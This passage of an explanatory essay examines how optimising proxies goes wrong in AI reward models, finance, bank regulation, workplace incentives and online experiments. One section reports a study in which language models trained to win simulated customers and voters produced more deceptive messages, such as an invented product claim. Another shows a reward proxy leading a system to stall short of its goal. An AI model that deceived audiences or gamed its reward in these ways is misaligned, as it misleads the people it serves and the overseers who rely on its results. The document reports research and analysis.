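2^x + 2^y ≤ 20.

The best feasible state has x and y both at about 3.32, for a total of 6.64. An optimiser that maximises only x ends with y at zero and x at about 4.25, since 2^4.25 + 2^0 is about 20. If the world starts at (3, 3), the goal falls from 6 to 4.25. The route matters too. Suppose the optimiser leaves y unchanged until it runs out of resources.

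| x (the proxy) | y | x + y (the goal) |
|---|---|---|
| 3.00 | 3.00 | 6.00 |
| 3.58 | 3.00 | 6.58 |
| 4.00 | 2.00 | 6.00 |
| 4.17 | 1.00 | 5.17 |
| 4.25 | 0.00 | 4.25 |

At first the goal rises with the proxy, because some resources are unused. After that, each further gain in x requires giving up more y than the last, and gaining the final quarter of a unit of x eliminates the remaining 2 units of y. Neth notes that machine-learning researchers have measured similar curves when training systems on simplified rewards.

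If the world starts at (2, 2) instead, the goal begins at 4. It rises to 6 as x increases to 4, then falls to 4.25, following the last rows of the table. The optimiser goes well past the best point on its route, but the goal still ends slightly higher than it began. So over-optimising a proxy doesn't necessarily leave people worse off than if they hadn't used it.

### Neth's objections to the compactness condition

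Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also offer a general condition for harm. The condition is that, for any level of the goal, the set of states that reach at least that level within the resource limit, ignoring the features' minimum values, is compact, which here means closed and bounded. Because the set is bounded, moving far enough in any one direction either exceeds the resource limit or takes the goal below the chosen level.

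They prove that this condition is equivalent to a guarantee of severe harm. For any proxy that omits a feature, and any level of the goal, the optimiser will eventually push the goal below that level if the omitted feature's minimum is low enough. In Neth's example, suppose y could fall to −10 instead of 0. The optimiser would lower y to −10, gain less than 0.1 of x in return, and leave the goal at about −5.7.

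Neth raises two objections. The first is that the condition is too weak to explain actual harm. The condition holds in the example that starts at (2, 2), yet the goal ends higher than it began because y cannot go below 0. The theorem only describes what would happen if the minimum were low enough. A referee, in a review published by the machine-learning conference NeurIPS (2020), similarly played down the theorem, summarising it as roughly showing that an optimiser will perform arbitrarily badly if there are arbitrarily bad states. This is a little unfair, since it is not obvious beforehand that an optimiser with an incomplete proxy would always end up in those states. But Neth is right that we can't use the theorem to determine whether a particular proxy will do harm when there is a limit to how bad things can get.

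The other objection is that the condition is too strong, because it excludes every goal with a lower bound. Suppose we replace x + y with 1/(1 + e^−(x+y)), which always lies between 0 and 1. The new goal ranks the states exactly as before, so the best state still has 3.32 of each, and the optimiser still ends in the same corner. But every state now has a value above 0, so the set of feasible states worth at least 0 extends downwards without end and is not compact. A condition for harm should not depend on the scale we use to express a ranking.

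Neth proposes two replacements. One, Minimal Balance, holds if, in every state that is best for the goal, at least one feature missing from the proxy is above its minimum. An optimiser that converges then can't end in a best state, because it drives all the missing features to their minimums. This guarantees that the final state is worse than the best state, but not that it is worse than the starting state. Minimal Balance holds in Neth's example whether it starts at (3, 3) or at (2, 2).

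Actual Balance is the condition for a loss. It holds if some missing feature is currently above its minimum, and every feasible state with that feature at its minimum is worse than the current one. In the example, the goal can be at most 4.25 when y is zero. Actual Balance therefore holds at (3, 3), where the goal is 6, and fails at (2, 2), where it is 4.

Actual Balance sorts the two cases correctly, but partly by assuming what we wanted to find out. The theorem already shows that the optimiser will drive the missing feature to its minimum, and Actual Balance adds that any such state would be worse than the present. Its value is mostly practical, because people can often judge whether it holds without writing down the whole goal. Neth's example is a university department that rewards its members for the number of papers they publish. The department need only ask whether it would be worse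 off than now if its papers became as insignificant as possible, however many there were. If so, it should not maximise the count.

The department cannot work out from this answer how far it can safely optimise the proxy. As Neth acknowledges, these results concern only where optimisation ends, not how quickly it gets there, and optimising a proxy may do a lot of good before it does any harm.

A reader commenting on Kwa and Thomas's post makes a different objection, that the resource model excludes improvements that require no sacrifice, such as sleeping in a bed instead of on the floor. This is overstated, since a world at (2, 2) has unused resources and can have more of both features. But the resource limit is fixed, so the model does exclude inventions that make more of everything possible. An optimiser that finds enough of these might improve the proxy for a long time before it had to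 sacrifice anything else.

### Proxies that change, and proxies that are slightly wrong

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that changing the proxy during optimisation can remove the problem altogether. For each feature, they calculate the ratio of how much a small increase adds to the goal to how much of the resource limit it uses up. At regular intervals, the person in charge gives the optimiser a new proxy that covers the features with the highest and lowest ratios, while the optimiser holds everything else constant. Under some further assumptions about the shape of the goal and the resource limit, this process leads to the best feasible state. Neth's example illustrates why. At (4, 2), giving up one unit of x frees enough resources to raise y from 2 to 3.58, so the proxy should stop rewarding x and start rewarding y at that point.

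Neth replies that this solution assumes away the difficulty. Choosing the right proxy at each step requires measuring every feature and knowing how much it matters at that moment, and someone who could do that would have little need for a proxy. This objection seems decisive against the full procedure, but weaker against the more modest idea of revising a proxy when something it omits has visibly got worse, because that requires much less knowledge.

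A proxy can also do serious damage without omitting anything. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) gives an example in which the proxy rewards the real goal correctly but adds a small reward for a useful step on the way. Suppose reaching the goal is worth 100, and afterwards it takes 1,000 steps on average before the system can reach it again. Pursuing the goal then yields about 0.1 per step. If the proxy also gives a reward of 5, a twentieth of the value of the goal, for every step spent at the halfway point, the system gets 50 times as much by staying there. A system that maximises this proxy will never reach the goal, although the proxy is wrong about only one state and by a seemingly small amount.

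## What happens to proxies in financial markets?

An investor who picks a trading rule because it made money in the past is using past returns as a proxy for future returns. If the rule then earns less, the investor may have overfitted by choosing a rule that had made money only by luck. Or the rule may have worked until other traders noticed it and competed the profit away, which is a behavioural response. Economists can sometimes tell these explanations apart because stock-market records cover thousands of companies over many decades.

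### The best of many worthless rules

Traders usually backtest a rule, which means trying it on historical prices, before they risk money on it. They often score the backtest with the Sharpe ratio, which is the average return in excess of a safe investment, such as government debt, divided by the standard deviation of those excess returns. A rule that earns an average of 8 percentage points a year more than government debt, with a standard deviation of 16 points, has a Sharpe ratio of 0.5.

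In *Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism* (2014), Bailey, Borwein and colleagues worked out how high the Sharpe ratio can get by luck alone. They considered rules with a true Sharpe ratio of zero, whose returns are normal and independent from one period to the next. Over y years, the measured Sharpe ratio of such a rule is roughly normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of 1/√y. In a one-year backtest, about one in six of these worthless rules therefore scores above 1, and the best of 10 scores 1.57 on average. Their formula gives the following figures for searches that try more rules.

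| Independent rules tried | Average best score, one-year backtest | Average best score, five-year backtest | Years of data that keep the average best score at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.57 | 0.70 | 2.5 |
| 45 | 2.24 | 1.00 | 5.0 |
| 100 | 2.53 | 1.13 | 6.4 |
| 1,000 | 3.26 | 1.46 | 10.6 |

The last column is what Bailey and colleagues call the minimum backtest length. If the average best score is m with one year of data, it is m/√y with y years. Setting this equal to some score S and solving for y gives

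y = (m/S)².

"Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism" advises a researcher with five years of data to try no more than 45 independent trading rules. It overstates the risk when it says that anyone who tries more is "almost guaranteed" to find a worthless rule with an annualised Sharpe ratio of 1. If all the rules are worthless, the chance that at least one scores above 1 is about 44 per cent with 45 rules and about 72 per cent with 100. The paper also notes that a backtest can be overfitted even if it is longer than the recommended minimum.

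Testing a hundred times as many rules requires only about four times as much data. But a computer can test a thousand rules very quickly, while researchers must wait eight years for another eight years of prices. Calculating how much data is needed also requires the number of rules tried, which Bailey and colleagues say researchers almost never report.

"Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism" describes a rule for trading at a fixed time each month. The trader chooses which day to enter the market, how long to stay in, how large a loss to accept before getting out, and whether to bet on a rise or a fall. Testing all 8,800 combinations on about four years of randomly generated daily prices, which contained no monthly pattern, produced a best Sharpe ratio of 1.27. A significance test that ignored the search put the probability that the rule's true ratio was below zero at less than 1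 per cent.

If all 8,800 rules had been independent, the best score would have averaged about 1.9. But many of the combinations make nearly the same trades, so the search amounted to far fewer independent attempts. A score of 1.27 over four years is roughly what the best of 100 independent rules would score on average.

An investor who adopted this rule would probably see it fail, because there was never a pattern behind it. The investor might wrongly conclude that other traders had discovered a pattern and exploited it.

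An investor who chooses the trading rule with the best backtest would not necessarily lose money. When Bailey and colleagues simulated returns that did not depend on past returns, the selected rules had an average Sharpe ratio of about 1.7 in the first half of the data and about zero in the second, so selection brought no benefit but did no harm apart from trading costs. The result was worse when a rule's accumulated profit tended to drift back to a fixed level. The rule with the largest past gains then tended to lose the most afterwards, so a better backtest predicted worse future returns.

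Bailey and colleagues conclude that when an adviser does not control for overfitting, a good backtest is a sign of negative future results. This follows if profits behave as they do in the second simulation, but not in general.

### Separating luck from competition

McLean and Pontiff (2016), in *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*, studied 97 characteristics of stocks, such as company size and recent returns, that 80 peer-reviewed studies had linked to later returns. For most of these predictors, they sorted stocks every month and formed a portfolio that bought the fifth expected to do best and sold short the fifth expected to do worst. Short selling means selling borrowed shares to profit if their price falls. The portfolio's return is the difference between the two groups' returns.

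They then divided each predictor's history into three periods.

| Period | Average length | Average monthly return | Estimated fall from the original sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original study's sample | 323 months | 0.582% | |
| After the sample, before publication | 56 months | 0.402% | 26% |
| After publication | 156 months | 0.264% | 58% |

The estimated falls differ slightly from those implied by the simple averages because McLean and Pontiff compared each predictor with its own earlier returns.

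The middle period helps to separate the two explanations. The original researchers had not seen these months when they chose the predictor, so any part of the return that came from luck should have disappeared. Most investors had not yet heard of the predictor, so few should have been competing to exploit it. But some may have seen early drafts or heard the work presented, and their trading would also have lowered returns. The 26 per cent fall is therefore an upper estimate of the effect of luck.

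After publication, returns lack the same part that was due to luck, and also whatever traders have competed away. The further fall of 32 percentage points is therefore a lower-bound estimate of the traders' effect. McLean and Pontiff could reject the possibilities that the average predictor was nothing but luck or that it was a fair reward for bearing risk. If it had been luck, returns would have dropped to zero as soon as the sample ended. If it had been a reward for risk, publication should have made no difference, because investors who already knew about the risk would have had no reason to change their portfolios.

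Investors can weaken a predictor of returns by buying the shares it favours, without manipulating anything. Suppose a share costs £100 and will be worth £110 in a year, so it returns 10 per cent. If investors learn that shares of this kind are cheap and bid the price up to £105, the return falls to 4.8 per cent. The predictor is now less useful to investors, but the price is closer to what the company is worth.

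Other evidence suggests that trading reduced the returns. After publication, trading volume rose in the stocks that the predictors selected, and short selling rose more in the stocks expected to do badly than in those expected to do well. Returns stayed higher for predictors whose stocks were hard to trade or had large price movements unrelated to the wider market, which makes the predictors costly or risky to exploit. A general downward trend in returns does not seem to explain the fall after publication, which was still 53 per cent when McLean and Pontiff compared predictors only within the same month.

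Returns hardly fell in the first 12 months after the original sample ended, which is puzzling because any part of them due to luck should have disappeared immediately. Monthly returns then fell by more than 0.2 percentage points, stayed at that level for the first two years after publication, and dropped further in the third and fourth years, perhaps because investors are slow to read journals. McLean and Pontiff warn that these shorter periods contain too little data for firm conclusions.

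Their estimates also changed as they worked. In a draft with 82 predictors, McLean and Pontiff (2013) put the first fall at about 10 per cent, which they could not distinguish from zero, and the second at about 35 per cent. The first fall is a safe upper estimate of luck's share of the original return only if nothing else, such as favourable market conditions, was raising returns in the years before publication.

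The average also doesn't show which predictors were real. A fall of 26 per cent could mean that luck slightly inflated the returns of all of them, or that about a quarter were worthless and the rest were sound. The predictors with the highest original returns declined the most, but either luck or trading could explain this, because those returns were likely to owe the most to luck and were also the most attractive to traders.

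Bailey and colleagues suspected that a large proportion of the backtests in academic journals were misleading. McLean and Pontiff's results suggest that this is too pessimistic for peer-reviewed stock predictors, because most of their average return persisted until publication. The results provide little evidence about the rules that investment firms find by searching through thousands of combinations.

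### When lenders respond to the model

In lending, the people who use a model can respond to it, as can the people it describes. In 2015, the economists Raghuram Rajan, Amit Seru and Vikrant Vig studied this in securitisation, which means bundling loans and selling them to investors.

An invented example shows how a default model can fail in such a market. Suppose a bank knows each applicant's credit score, and its staff also find out whether the applicant's job is secure. Among applicants with a certain score, half have secure jobs, and 4 per cent of them would default. The other half have insecure jobs, and 16 per cent would default. While the bank keeps its loans, it turns down the second group, so it records a default rate of 4 per cent at that score.

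Now suppose the bank can sell its loans at a price that depends only on the score. It no longer bears the losses, so it stops asking about jobs and lends to everyone. The default rate at that score rises to 10 per cent, but a model based on the old records still predicts 4 per cent. The model is wrong because the old default rate depended on checks the bank has stopped making, even though no borrower has changed and nobody has falsified a score.

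The Basel II rules, which Germany introduced in 2007, gave banks a different reason to change how they measured risk. Regulators require banks to finance part of their lending with shareholders' money, known as capital, which absorbs losses. Under the earlier rules, all loans in a broad category had the same capital requirement. Basel II allowed a bank to use its own models to estimate each borrower's probability of default, and to hold less capital against loans to borrowers with low estimates. A bank could therefore reduce its capital requirement by producing lower estimates.

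*Internally‐Assessed Bank Capital Requirements and Loan Portfolio Spreads* (2023) describes a general consensus that banks' internal models lower their capital requirements. Lower requirements alone do not show that banks understated risk, because the rules were meant to lower the requirement for safe loans. To show that, we would need to know how much risk the same bank, or another bank lending to the same borrower, would have estimated if its capital requirement had not depended on the estimate.

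In *The limits of model-based regulation*, Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2022) used German loan records to compare different banks' risk estimates for the same company. Supervisors had to approve each risk model before a bank could use it to set capital, so banks switched to the new system one loan portfolio at a time. A company could therefore have loans from two large banks, one already using its model to set capital for the loan and the other still waiting for approval. Both banks estimated the probability that the company would default within a year, but only the first could hold less capital by giving a low estimate.

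For the same company in the same year, banks whose capital requirements depended on the estimate reported default probabilities 22 to 29 per cent lower than banks whose requirements did not. If a bank in the second group put the probability at the median of 0.38 per cent, a bank in the first would put it at about 0.27 to 0.30 per cent. The lower estimates reduced capital requirements by 12.5 to 17.5 per cent, although actual losses on these loans were similar or higher.

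Behn and colleagues calculate that using actual default rates instead of the reported probabilities would have raised the required capital for all loans under the new system by €34.7 billion, or 76 per cent. In an earlier version of the study, they reported that the banks' models underpredicted default rates by 0.5 to 1 percentage point.

Banks disagreed about the same company in a way that matched their incentives. An unexpected recession could make every bank's estimates too low, but it would not explain this disagreement. Banks also charged similar or higher interest rates on loans under the new system, even though their reported probabilities of default implied that those loans were safer. The interest rates predicted defaults better than the reported probabilities did. Capital requirements did not depend on the interest rate, so banks had no regulatory reason to distort it.

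The gap was larger at banks with more to gain from understating risk, such as those short of capital, and under the version of the rules that gave banks more discretion.

But banks do not seem to have simply lowered their estimates of default risk for existing customers, because Behn and colleagues found no significant change in a company's estimate when its loan moved to the new system. The underestimation was worse for newer loans. The shortfall between predicted and actual default rates was about 0.8 percentage points larger in 2009, and 1 point larger in 2010, for loans made in the 12 months after the reform than for loans made in the 12 months before.

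One possible reason is that loan officers became less willing to record bad news that supervisors would find hard to verify. Behn and colleagues compare the change to Goodhart's law and regard deliberate optimisation by banks as the most natural explanation, though not the only one. The evidence for a behavioural response is strong whether or not anyone intended to deceive the regulator.

The reform also shifted lending towards the largest banks, the only ones that could afford the new system. They expanded their lending by about 9 per cent relative to banks that kept the old one. In a later review, *Model-Based Capital Regulation*, Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2025) conclude that large banks often used their discretion to reduce their capital, and they favour simpler rules.

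### Is profit a good proxy?

Markets also use a proxy, profit, to reward companies. Profitable companies grow and unprofitable ones close, and defenders of this system say that profit reflects value to customers. *Proxyeconomics, the inevitable corruption of proxy-based competition* (Braganza, 2018) treats profit as one of many imperfect measures that societies use to rank competitors, along with test scores in schools and publication counts in science.

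Braganza's theory takes the form of a computer simulation. Each competitor has a "practice", or way of working, which we can picture as an arrow. One direction raises the proxy fastest and another raises the goal fastest. If a competitor aims entirely at the proxy, each unit of effort changes the goal by

cos(angle between the two directions).

At an angle of 60 degrees, a unit of effort still adds half a unit to the goal. At 90 degrees it adds nothing, and at 120 degrees it subtracts half a unit.

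In each round of the simulation, competitors first decide how hard to work, based on their rank on the proxy and how much they care about the goal for its own sake. Then some of the lowest-ranked drop out. New competitors replace them, inheriting the practices of successful ones with small random changes. The intensity of competition is the share of competitors at risk of dropping out, so at 0.9 only the top 10 per cent are safe.

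In the main version, practices pass mostly from one generation to the next, so the whole population can shift towards the proxy without anyone deciding to cheat. This may explain why people in such systems often complain about the measure but feel unable to ignore it. The shift may be only partial. Braganza finds that the population settles at a fairly stable level of "corruption", which depends on how much information the proxy carries and how strongly the competitors care about the goal. The intensity of competition affects the strength of the pressure towards that level, and competitors work hardest when competition is moderate.

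These results are less gloomy than the title's "inevitable" suggests. If the angle is below 90 degrees, even a competitor who cares only about the proxy does some good, and competition may make them work harder. The angle is a setting in the simulation, but in a real market it can be narrowed. Customers can learn which products are bad and governments can fine companies that pollute, and both bring profit closer to the goal.

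John and colleagues, including Braganza, later put more weight on forces that limit the damage, such as the threat of bankruptcy, and suggested that these forces may be weak where a failure persists. Competition can also limit the damage. A bank that pays its staff by the number of loans they make will lose money if the loans are bad, and a rival with better targets may take its business.

This argument seems right about proxies inside a company, but it doesn't show that competition corrects the flaws in profit as a proxy. The rival wins because its targets lead to more profit. If both banks can make money by selling bad loans to investors who cannot judge the loans, competition will favour the bank that sells more.

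### Training language models to win customers

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested a version of this problem on language models. They trained two small models, Qwen and Llama, to compete for customers, voters and social-media users. In the sales task, a model read a real product description and wrote two pitches. Another language model then played 20 customers with different biographies, each of whom chose a pitch. The researchers trained the first model to write more like the pitch most customers chose. In a second method, the model also learned to predict the customers' written comments. The voter task used biographies of political candidates instead of product descriptions, and the social-media task used news articles.

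The simulated audience saw only the messages, not the descriptions or articles behind them, so it could not tell a true claim from a well-written made-up one. One pitch for a watch case praised its "soft and flexible silicone material", although the product description did not mention silicone.

The table gives results for the second method, which produced larger gains on average. The gain is how far above 50% the trained model scored in contests against its untrained version, in percentage points. A third language model judged how many messages were deceptive, and its judgements mostly matched human checks on a small sample.

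| Model and task | Gain in win rate | Deceptive messages before training | Deceptive messages after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, sales | 0.5 points | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Llama, sales | 5.9 points | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Qwen, elections | 3.0 points | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Llama, elections | 4.9 points | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Qwen, social media | 7.5 points | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Llama, social media | 2.4 points | 7.8% | 5.5% |

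Deception rose in five of the six cases, even though the models had instructions to stay truthful. The clearest rise was in Qwen's social-media posts, from about 17 to 49 in 1,024. Deception in its sales pitches rose only from about 9 to 13, which could easily be chance, and training had barely improved its sales. Llama's social-media posts became more popular and more accurate, so success with an audience that cannot check facts does not always require deception.

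El and Zou summarise the sales results as a 6.3 per cent increase in sales with a 14.0 per cent rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different training methods. With the method that produced the 6.3-point gain, deceptive pitches rose by 5.7 per cent, from 2.28 to 2.41 per cent of the total. The study also compares trained models with untrained ones, not with models trained on randomly chosen pitches. Some of the added errors may therefore come from the training itself rather than from the audience's preferences.

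The results also depended on how El and Zou simulated the audience. When they described people by age, income and similar facts instead of with biographies, the models still learned to win, and misrepresentation in sales and populist language in elections still increased. But election disinformation did not change on average, and encouragement of harmful behaviour fell slightly.

El and Zou also showed pairs of product descriptions to real people and asked which would make them more likely to buy. The participants chose the trained Llama model's version in 520 of 925 cases, or 56.2 per cent, almost exactly the advantage the simulation predicted. This is good evidence that the persuasive skill carries over to people, but weaker evidence about a real market, where a buyer who expects silicone and receives something else can return the case and leave a bad review. El and Zou acknowledge that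 real users might punish invented claims, which could make deception less profitable than it was in training.

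## What happens to proxies inside companies?

A customer who feels cheated can return the product and buy from someone else, but a company has less protection against the harmful effects of its own targets. Managers see only part of what their employees do, and if they reward that part, employees may neglect the rest. Economists call this a principal–agent problem, in which the principal (the company) wants a result and relies on the agent (the employee) to produce it.

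### Paying for one task out of two

Companies often pay fixed wages even when they have good, objective measures of output and their employees respond strongly to incentive pay. *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) argues that this is because most jobs involve several tasks, and paying for one changes how much effort people put into the others.

Suppose a technician services boilers. Each day she chooses how many to service, a, and how much care to take over each one, b. The company can count the boilers but cannot see the care, and her work is worth a × b to it. She receives a fixed wage plus a bonus of β per boiler. She also takes some pride in both parts of the job, and finds extra effort increasingly tiring, so she maximises

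βa + 6(a + b) − ½(a² + b²) − ½ab.

The first term is her bonus, the second is her pride in the work, and the other two are the cost of her effort. The last term makes the tasks compete, because the more effort she puts into one, the more tiring it is to do extra work on the other. Setting the derivatives with respect to a and b to zero gives

a = 4 + 4β/3 and b = 4 − 2β/3.

| Bonus per boiler (β) | Boilers serviced (a) | Care per boiler (b) | Value to the company (a × b) |
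|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 4 | 16 |
| 1.5 | 6 | 3 | 18 |
| 3 | 8 | 2 | 16 |
| 4.5 | 10 | 1 | 10 |
| 6 | 12 | 0 | 0 |

As the bonus rises, the technician works harder overall and services up to three times as many boilers. But the value of her work peaks at a bonus of 1.5 and falls to zero at 6. The best bonus is about 0.9 if the company must also compensate her for the extra effort.

Without the last term, the technician would choose b = 6 whatever the bonus, and paying for output would not harm quality. Her pride matters too, because without it she would do nothing for a fixed wage. The argument for weak incentives, which act here as a kind of regularisation, is therefore strongest where tasks compete for effort and people would do a reasonable job without a bonus.

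Teaching may be such a case. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) recounts Holmstrom and Milgrom's example of a school that pays teachers a fixed salary even though it could easily pay them by their pupils' test scores. Paying by scores would draw teachers' time away from skills that are harder to measure, such as creative problem-solving.

### Distortion and risk

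Like Braganza's simulation, the economics of pay uses the angle between proxy and goal. *Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts* (Baker, 2002) describes any performance measure by two numbers, its distortion and its risk, and the distortion depends on this angle.

Let f be a list of how much each kind of effort adds to the company's value, and g a list of how much each adds to the measure. If the company pays β per unit of the measure, and the cost of effort is half the sum of its squares, the employee's best choice is to supply effort βg. The value this creates, minus the cost of the effort, is

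β(f·g) − ½β²|g|².

This is largest when β = f·g/|g|². It then equals ½|f|²cos²θ, where θ is the angle between f and g. With a perfect measure, θ is zero and the gain is ½|f|². So cos²θ is the largest share of the possible gain that the company can get by paying for this measure. That share is a half at 45 degrees, a quarter at 60 and zero at 90.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield give the example of a garage that pays its mechanics for completed repairs, which they credit to a 1994 paper by Baker, Robert Gibbons and Kevin Murphy. Suppose a unit of effort on repairs adds 1 to both the repair count and the garage's value, while a unit of effort on honest diagnosis adds nothing to the count and 2 to the value. The angle between the count and the value is then about 63 degrees, and the best bonus achieves a fifth of the possible gain.

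Risk is the part of the measure that depends on luck. An employee who dislikes uncertain pay must receive more to accept it, so the best bonus falls to

β = f·g/(|g|² + rσ²),

where σ² is the variance due to luck and r is how strongly the employee dislikes risk. Averaging the count over more months reduces the luck but not the angle, so a distorted measure is a misspecified proxy.

The calculation includes only the kinds of effort the company has thought of. Mechanics who earn more for each repair may start recommending unnecessary repairs, which was the danger in the 1994 example. This raises the count and damages the garage's reputation. Before the bonus was introduced, nobody had a reason to mislead customers, so a garage that measured the angle then would have found it smaller than it later became.

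### What salespeople do with targets

Sales staff often earn a higher rate of commission once their sales for the quarter pass a set level. Suppose the rate is 2 per cent on the first $1 million and 10 per cent on anything above it. A salesperson with two $1 million deals earns $40,000 if she closes them in different quarters. If she gives the second customer a 5 per cent discount to sign early, so that both deals fall in the same quarter, she earns $115,000. The company receives $50,000 less from the customer and pays $75,000 more in commission.

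Larkin (2014), in *The Cost of High-Powered Incentives*, found this kind of behaviour at a leading vendor of business software. Salespeople agreed to significantly lower prices in quarters when they had a financial reason to close a deal, and the mispricing cost the vendor 6 to 8 per cent of its revenue. This is good evidence that they gamed the commission scheme. But the figure is not the net cost of paying commission, because commission may also have led some staff to sell more, and a different scheme, such as one with a cap, would have had its own costs.

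The form of a reward can matter as well as its size. In *The Negative Consequences of Loss-Framed Performance Incentives*, Pierce reports an experiment that randomly assigned 294 car dealerships to receive sales bonuses before or after the sales period. Those paid in advance had to return the money if they missed their targets. The bonuses were the same size, but prepayment reduced sales by an estimated 5 per cent, or $45 million over four months. Pierce links the fall to a stronger incentive to game the targets. Because the timing was random, the experiment is firmer evidence that prepayment reduced sales than a comparison of one company's good and bad quarters would be.

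The software vendor's customers in Larkin's study wanted what they bought, but employees at the bank Wells Fargo secretly opened accounts that customers had not asked for. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a US regulator, fined the bank $100 million for this in September 2016. It found that employees had opened the accounts to meet sales targets and earn bonuses, and that more than two million deposit and credit-card accounts might have been unauthorised. The bank wanted customers to use more of its services, and the number of accounts was a proxy for this. Secret accounts raised that number without customers using more of the bank's services.

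### Why piece rates worked at Safelite

Despite these cases, paying by results can benefit a company. In 1994 and 1995 Safelite, a US company that replaces car windscreens, gradually moved its workers from hourly wages to piece rates, which pay a set amount for each job. Lazear (2000), in *Performance Pay and Productivity*, found that output per worker rose by 44 per cent and profits also rose. In an earlier version of the paper, he put the gain in output at about 20 to 36 per cent, depending on what he held constant, and found that workers received about half of the worker-specific gain as higher wages.

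Part of the 44 per cent came from piece rates attracting more able workers, rather than from the same people working harder. New managers had also recently taken over and may have improved other things. Still, profits rose, which would be unlikely if installers had simply done more jobs badly.

One reason for the success is that installers had a lot of spare time. *Performance Pay at Safelite Auto Glass (A)*, by Hall, Lazear and Madigan, quotes the chief executive, John Barlow, as saying that fitting a windscreen takes an hour, not counting travel, yet installers were fitting two and a half in an eight-hour day. Like the optimiser that starts at (2, 2) in Neth's example, the installers could raise the proxy for some time before they had to sacrifice anything else.

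Safelite could also detect bad work. According to the website Living Economics, which cites press reports from 1996 and 1997, a computer system traced each job to one installer, who had to fix any faults at his own expense. Suppose rushing a job saves 15 minutes and a faulty one takes an hour to put right. Rushing then saves the installer time on average only if it raises the chance of a fault by less than 25 percentage points. Safelite was in effect paying for properly fitted windscreens, which is much closer to its goal than paying for every windscreen fitted. The boiler company in the earlier example could copy this rule only if it could tell which breakdowns were the technician's fault.

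### The winners of online experiments

A company can also mislead itself when nobody is gaming a metric. Many companies test a change to their website by showing it to a random group of users and comparing them with users who see the old version. They then keep the changes that seem to work.

Suppose a company tests 1,000 changes in a year. Their true effects on revenue are normally distributed with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.1 per cent, and the error in each measurement has the same distribution. The company launches every change with a measured gain above 0.2 per cent. It will launch about 79, with an average measured gain of 0.26 per cent and an average true gain of 0.13 per cent. If it adds up the measured gains, it will expect these changes to raise revenue by about 21 per cent, but they will raise it by about 10 per cent.

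This bias is ordinary overfitting. Minyong Lee and Milan Shen described it in 2018, in work on experiments at Airbnb, and proposed a correction. The company can check for it by repeating the experiments with new users, or by comparing users who see all 79 changes with a group who see none of them. With 100 times as many users in each test, the expected and actual totals would nearly agree.

In 2012, Ron Kohavi and colleagues described an experiment at Microsoft's search engine, Bing, in which a bug gave some users very poor search results. Queries per person rose by more than 10 per cent and revenue per person by more than 30 per cent, because people had to search again to find what they wanted and the advertisements looked better beside worse results. Both gains were real and would probably have appeared again in a repeat of the experiment, so including more users would not have helped.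 But a search engine that kept such a change would soon lose its users.

Kohavi and colleagues traced the problem to what the query count contains. The number of queries per user in a month is

queries per session × sessions per user,

where a session is one visit to look something up. Good results should lower the first number, because people find the answer sooner, and raise the second, because they come back. The total can go up for a good reason or a bad one, so they recommended counting sessions per user instead. The original proxy was misspecified, and no correction for luck would have revealed it.

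### Ranking staff by their use of AI

In 2026 some technology companies ranked employees by how many AI tokens each one used. A token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one, and AI companies usually charge by the number of tokens their models process. At Meta, an employee built a leaderboard that covered more than 85,000 colleagues and gave out titles such as "Token Legend". The Decoder reported that some employees left AI agents running for hours to increase their totals.

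According to Fortune (2026), employees on the leaderboard used over 60 trillion tokens in 30 days, and the top user averaged 281 billion. At $5 per million tokens, the price Fortune used, 281 billion tokens would cost about $1.4 million. The employee later took the leaderboard down, and Meta said it had not asked for this.

Ars Technica's *Amazon employees are "tokenmaxxing" due to pressure to use AI tools* (2026) describes similar behaviour at Amazon, where some staff said colleagues were automating unnecessary tasks to use more tokens. Amazon had told employees that token use would not affect their performance reviews, but Fortune (2026) reported that several feared managers were looking at it anyway. A measure may therefore change behaviour even without a formal reward. Amazon later scrapped its leaderboard, and Dave Treadwell, a senior vice-president, told staff not to use AI "just for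 the sake of using AI" (Fortune, 2026).

These reports rely heavily on unnamed employees and do not establish how much of the usage was wasteful. But tokens were a poor proxy from the start, because they are a cost. Ranking programmers by the tokens they use is a bit like ranking delivery drivers by the fuel they burn. Token counts may be useful for finding people who have never tried the tools, but much less useful for comparing those who have.

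### A target for finished code

Counting finished work seems more sensible. Programmers usually submit a change to a shared program as a pull request, which colleagues can check before they merge it. In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a medium-sized software company set a goal of using AI to double merged pull requests per engineer within 12 months. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed the company's programmers from January 2024 to April 2026, using records of 802 people and 196,212 pull requests.

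| | Before the target | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active programmer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Median size of a pull request | 35 lines | 61 lines |
| Pull requests with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a written human comment | 39% | 21% |
| Pull requests with an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The company reached its target in the tenth month. To estimate how much of this was due to AI, He and colleagues compared the change in each programmer's output after they started using it with the change among programmers whose use stayed the same in those months. Their main estimate is that AI raised output by 46 per cent at the level of use in April 2026. Two other methods, which compare each new user only with people who had not yet started, gave an average gain of 14 to 18 per cent, and one of these estimates was not statistically significant.

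A study by He and colleagues found little sign that programmers hit the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. Pull requests became larger, and new features and bug fixes increased faster than routine maintenance. The announcement itself was associated with a rise in output of only about 10 per cent, and most of the increase came as people gained experience with AI. Extra working days explained at most a fifth of the gain.

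The timing is the most convincing of these checks. The size of pull requests is weaker evidence against gaming, because AI can write long changes as easily as short ones. The rise in bug fixes is also ambiguous, because some of the bugs may have been in the new AI-written code. He and colleagues acknowledge that none of their checks measures what the extra code achieved. Their method also cancels out anything that all programmers did at once, so it could miss gaming that spread gradually through the whole company.

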